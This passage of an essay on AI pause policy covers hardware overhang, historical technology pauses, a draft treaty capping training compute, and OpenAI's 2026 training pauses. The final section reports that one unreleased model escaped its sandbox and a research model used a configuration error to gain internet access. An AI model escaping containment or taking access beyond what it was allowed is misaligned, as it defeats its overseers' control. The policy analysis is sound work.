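Altman's position became easier to criticize when he later sought to expand the production of AI chips, because this would add to the stock of hardware that his argument treated as dangerous. Chips that run chatbots could be switched to running an AGI once one exists, so the new chips would be part of the relevant surplus even if his company never left them idle.

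Readers of *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong post that reproduced parts of the essay, raised other problems. One observed that developers could still greatly increase their training runs over the next few years, so if AGI came before they had, it would leave more room for a quick increase than if it came later. Another worried that ChatGPT had brought AGI closer while making coordination worse. A third, less sure that Altman was wrong, said that after a ten-year delay an AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop, and that better algorithms found in the meantime would make it even easier for small projects to build one.

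The third reader's point is the best argument about rivals for building AGI sooner. If the first AGI is built while it still takes an enormous cluster, perhaps a dozen organisations can follow immediately, rather than thousands. But whenever the first AGI is built, the cost of building another will keep falling. Building sooner therefore means fewer immediate followers, but it also leaves everyone less time to prepare for the later ones.

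### Pauses in other technologies

If a pause in AI would cause a leap afterwards, other technologies should show the same pattern. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined several hundred graphs of technological progress from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries. It looked for cases where something outside a technology, such as a law or a war, halted its progress while one of its main inputs kept improving, and the better input then brought the technology rapidly back to its old trend.

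No technology fitted completely, but the land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939 because the Second World War diverted industry, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Drivers made little further progress until 1963, when a jet-propelled car took the record for the first time. Speeds then rose quickly for two years but did not quite reach the pre-war trend, and another pause followed. The cars cost at most tens of millions of dollars, and few people were trying to break the record. If it had mattered more, somebody might have fitted a jet engine to a car earlier.

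Growth in the capacity of optical cables paused, and capacity then returned quickly to trend. The pause had a technical cause, since the next generation of cables needed three changes to work together, where most earlier ones had needed one. Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, might have produced a similar pattern in the cost of alcohol, because other countries kept producing it and industry kept improving. There are no good figures for that cost before or after the ban, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

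AI Impacts offers several possible explanations. Governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, scientists suspended experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and later resumed them under strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and students, who may not come back. And it can reduce demand for the input, so the input improves more slowly. AI Impacts concludes that a leap after a pause in AI is possible but should not be the default expectation.

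The search is less conclusive than its size suggests. Few of those hundreds of technologies can have gone through a long, externally imposed halt that later ended, so most of the graphs give no evidence of what happens after one. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a LessWrong discussion of the results, includes the American navy between the world wars as a possible further case. The reply was that other great powers' navies showed nothing similar, and that a navy's size mostly reflects the international situation.

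A commenter on the AI Impacts blog objected that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, so little accumulates when that research stops, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. How much cheaper it would get depends on the kind of pause. If a ban made AI companies stop buying chips, chipmakers would lose some of their largest customers and have less reason to improve their products. If it stopped only the training of new frontier models, while millions of people kept using the old ones, demand for chips could stay high and a hardware overhang would build up.

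### Why a cap on compute has to fall

A treaty that limited training compute would not have to end on a fixed date, so it might avoid a sudden leap. But if the limit never changed, better algorithms would allow increasingly capable systems within it. Earlier proposals already allowed for this. *Taking control* (2023) would require an international body to update its thresholds as new techniques get more out of the same compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that other proposals also call for regular revision.

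Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, about one five-hundredth of the estimated total for Grok 4. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and inspectors. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The coalition's technical body could change these limits, which Scher and colleagues describe as guesses.

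Somebody with an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could complete a run of 10^22 operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10^24, which makes cheating slow. After two years of threefold annual progress, though, the same cluster could reach the same capability in only 11 weeks. The table shows how far the limits would have to fall to keep that capability out of reach.

| Years of further research | Training limit, threefold gain a year | Unmonitored chips (H100s), threefold gain | Training limit, tenfold gain a year |
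|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^23 | 5 | 10^23 |
| 2 | 10^23 | 2 | 10^22 |
| 3 | 4 × 10^22 | 0.6 | 10^21 |
| 5 | 4 × 10^21 | 0.07 | 10^19 |

If efficiency tripled every year, inspectors would have to monitor single chips within three years and gaming computers within five. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore want the coalition to restrict research too, although they dislike the idea.

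They also fear sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer design cut the operations needed about sevenfold, equal to around two years' progress at once. Another jump like that might come with little warning. A different kind of AI that needed far less compute would be worse, because limits on chips might not affect it.

The draft would ban research that advances towards superintelligence and restrict larger training runs to methods on an approved list. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. That is plausible for language models, whose developers mostly need large clusters to test their ideas, but much less so for the research Byrnes worries about, in which people work with toy models on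 ordinary computers.

Even a strict halt would leave some risk, because the draft agreement lets existing chips keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues admit that a country that broke the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly, before others could intervene. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the time needed to build it to a decade or more, but would also end most present uses of AI. They preferred the milder version as a compromise and acknowledge that governments do not yet have the will to adopt even that.

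### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The leading companies have tried only brief and partial restraint. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. For two weeks, the company stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

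The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and stopped using them internally. It resumed both after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also dates the restart to 1 October.

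Rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, four days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during the second pause. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. But OpenAI was releasing models too, since a pause in training doesn't stop a company from selling what it has already trained. Its release list has GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later.

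In late September, OpenAI also decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised it to do. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

By then, two rivals had passed OpenAI's September flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on some measures. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives scores on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis: 65 for Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 57 for the older GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents'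 Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work.

This sequence fits the claim that rivals overtake a leader who stops, but it would probably have looked much the same if OpenAI had never paused. The top developers had been passing each other every few weeks or months since 2025. Rivals must have started work on the models they released in September well before the pause. Nobody knows when OpenAI would have finished GPT-6.2 Astra without the pause. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra may have reduced the company's public lead more than the lost weeks of training did.

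The pauses also involved one company for a few weeks, while its competitors, the chip factories and most AI research carried on. They therefore resemble only the weakest of the three kinds of restraint, and they were too short to affect how many actors could follow. A better test would be for every company with a very large cluster to stop for a year or more, which none of them has tried.
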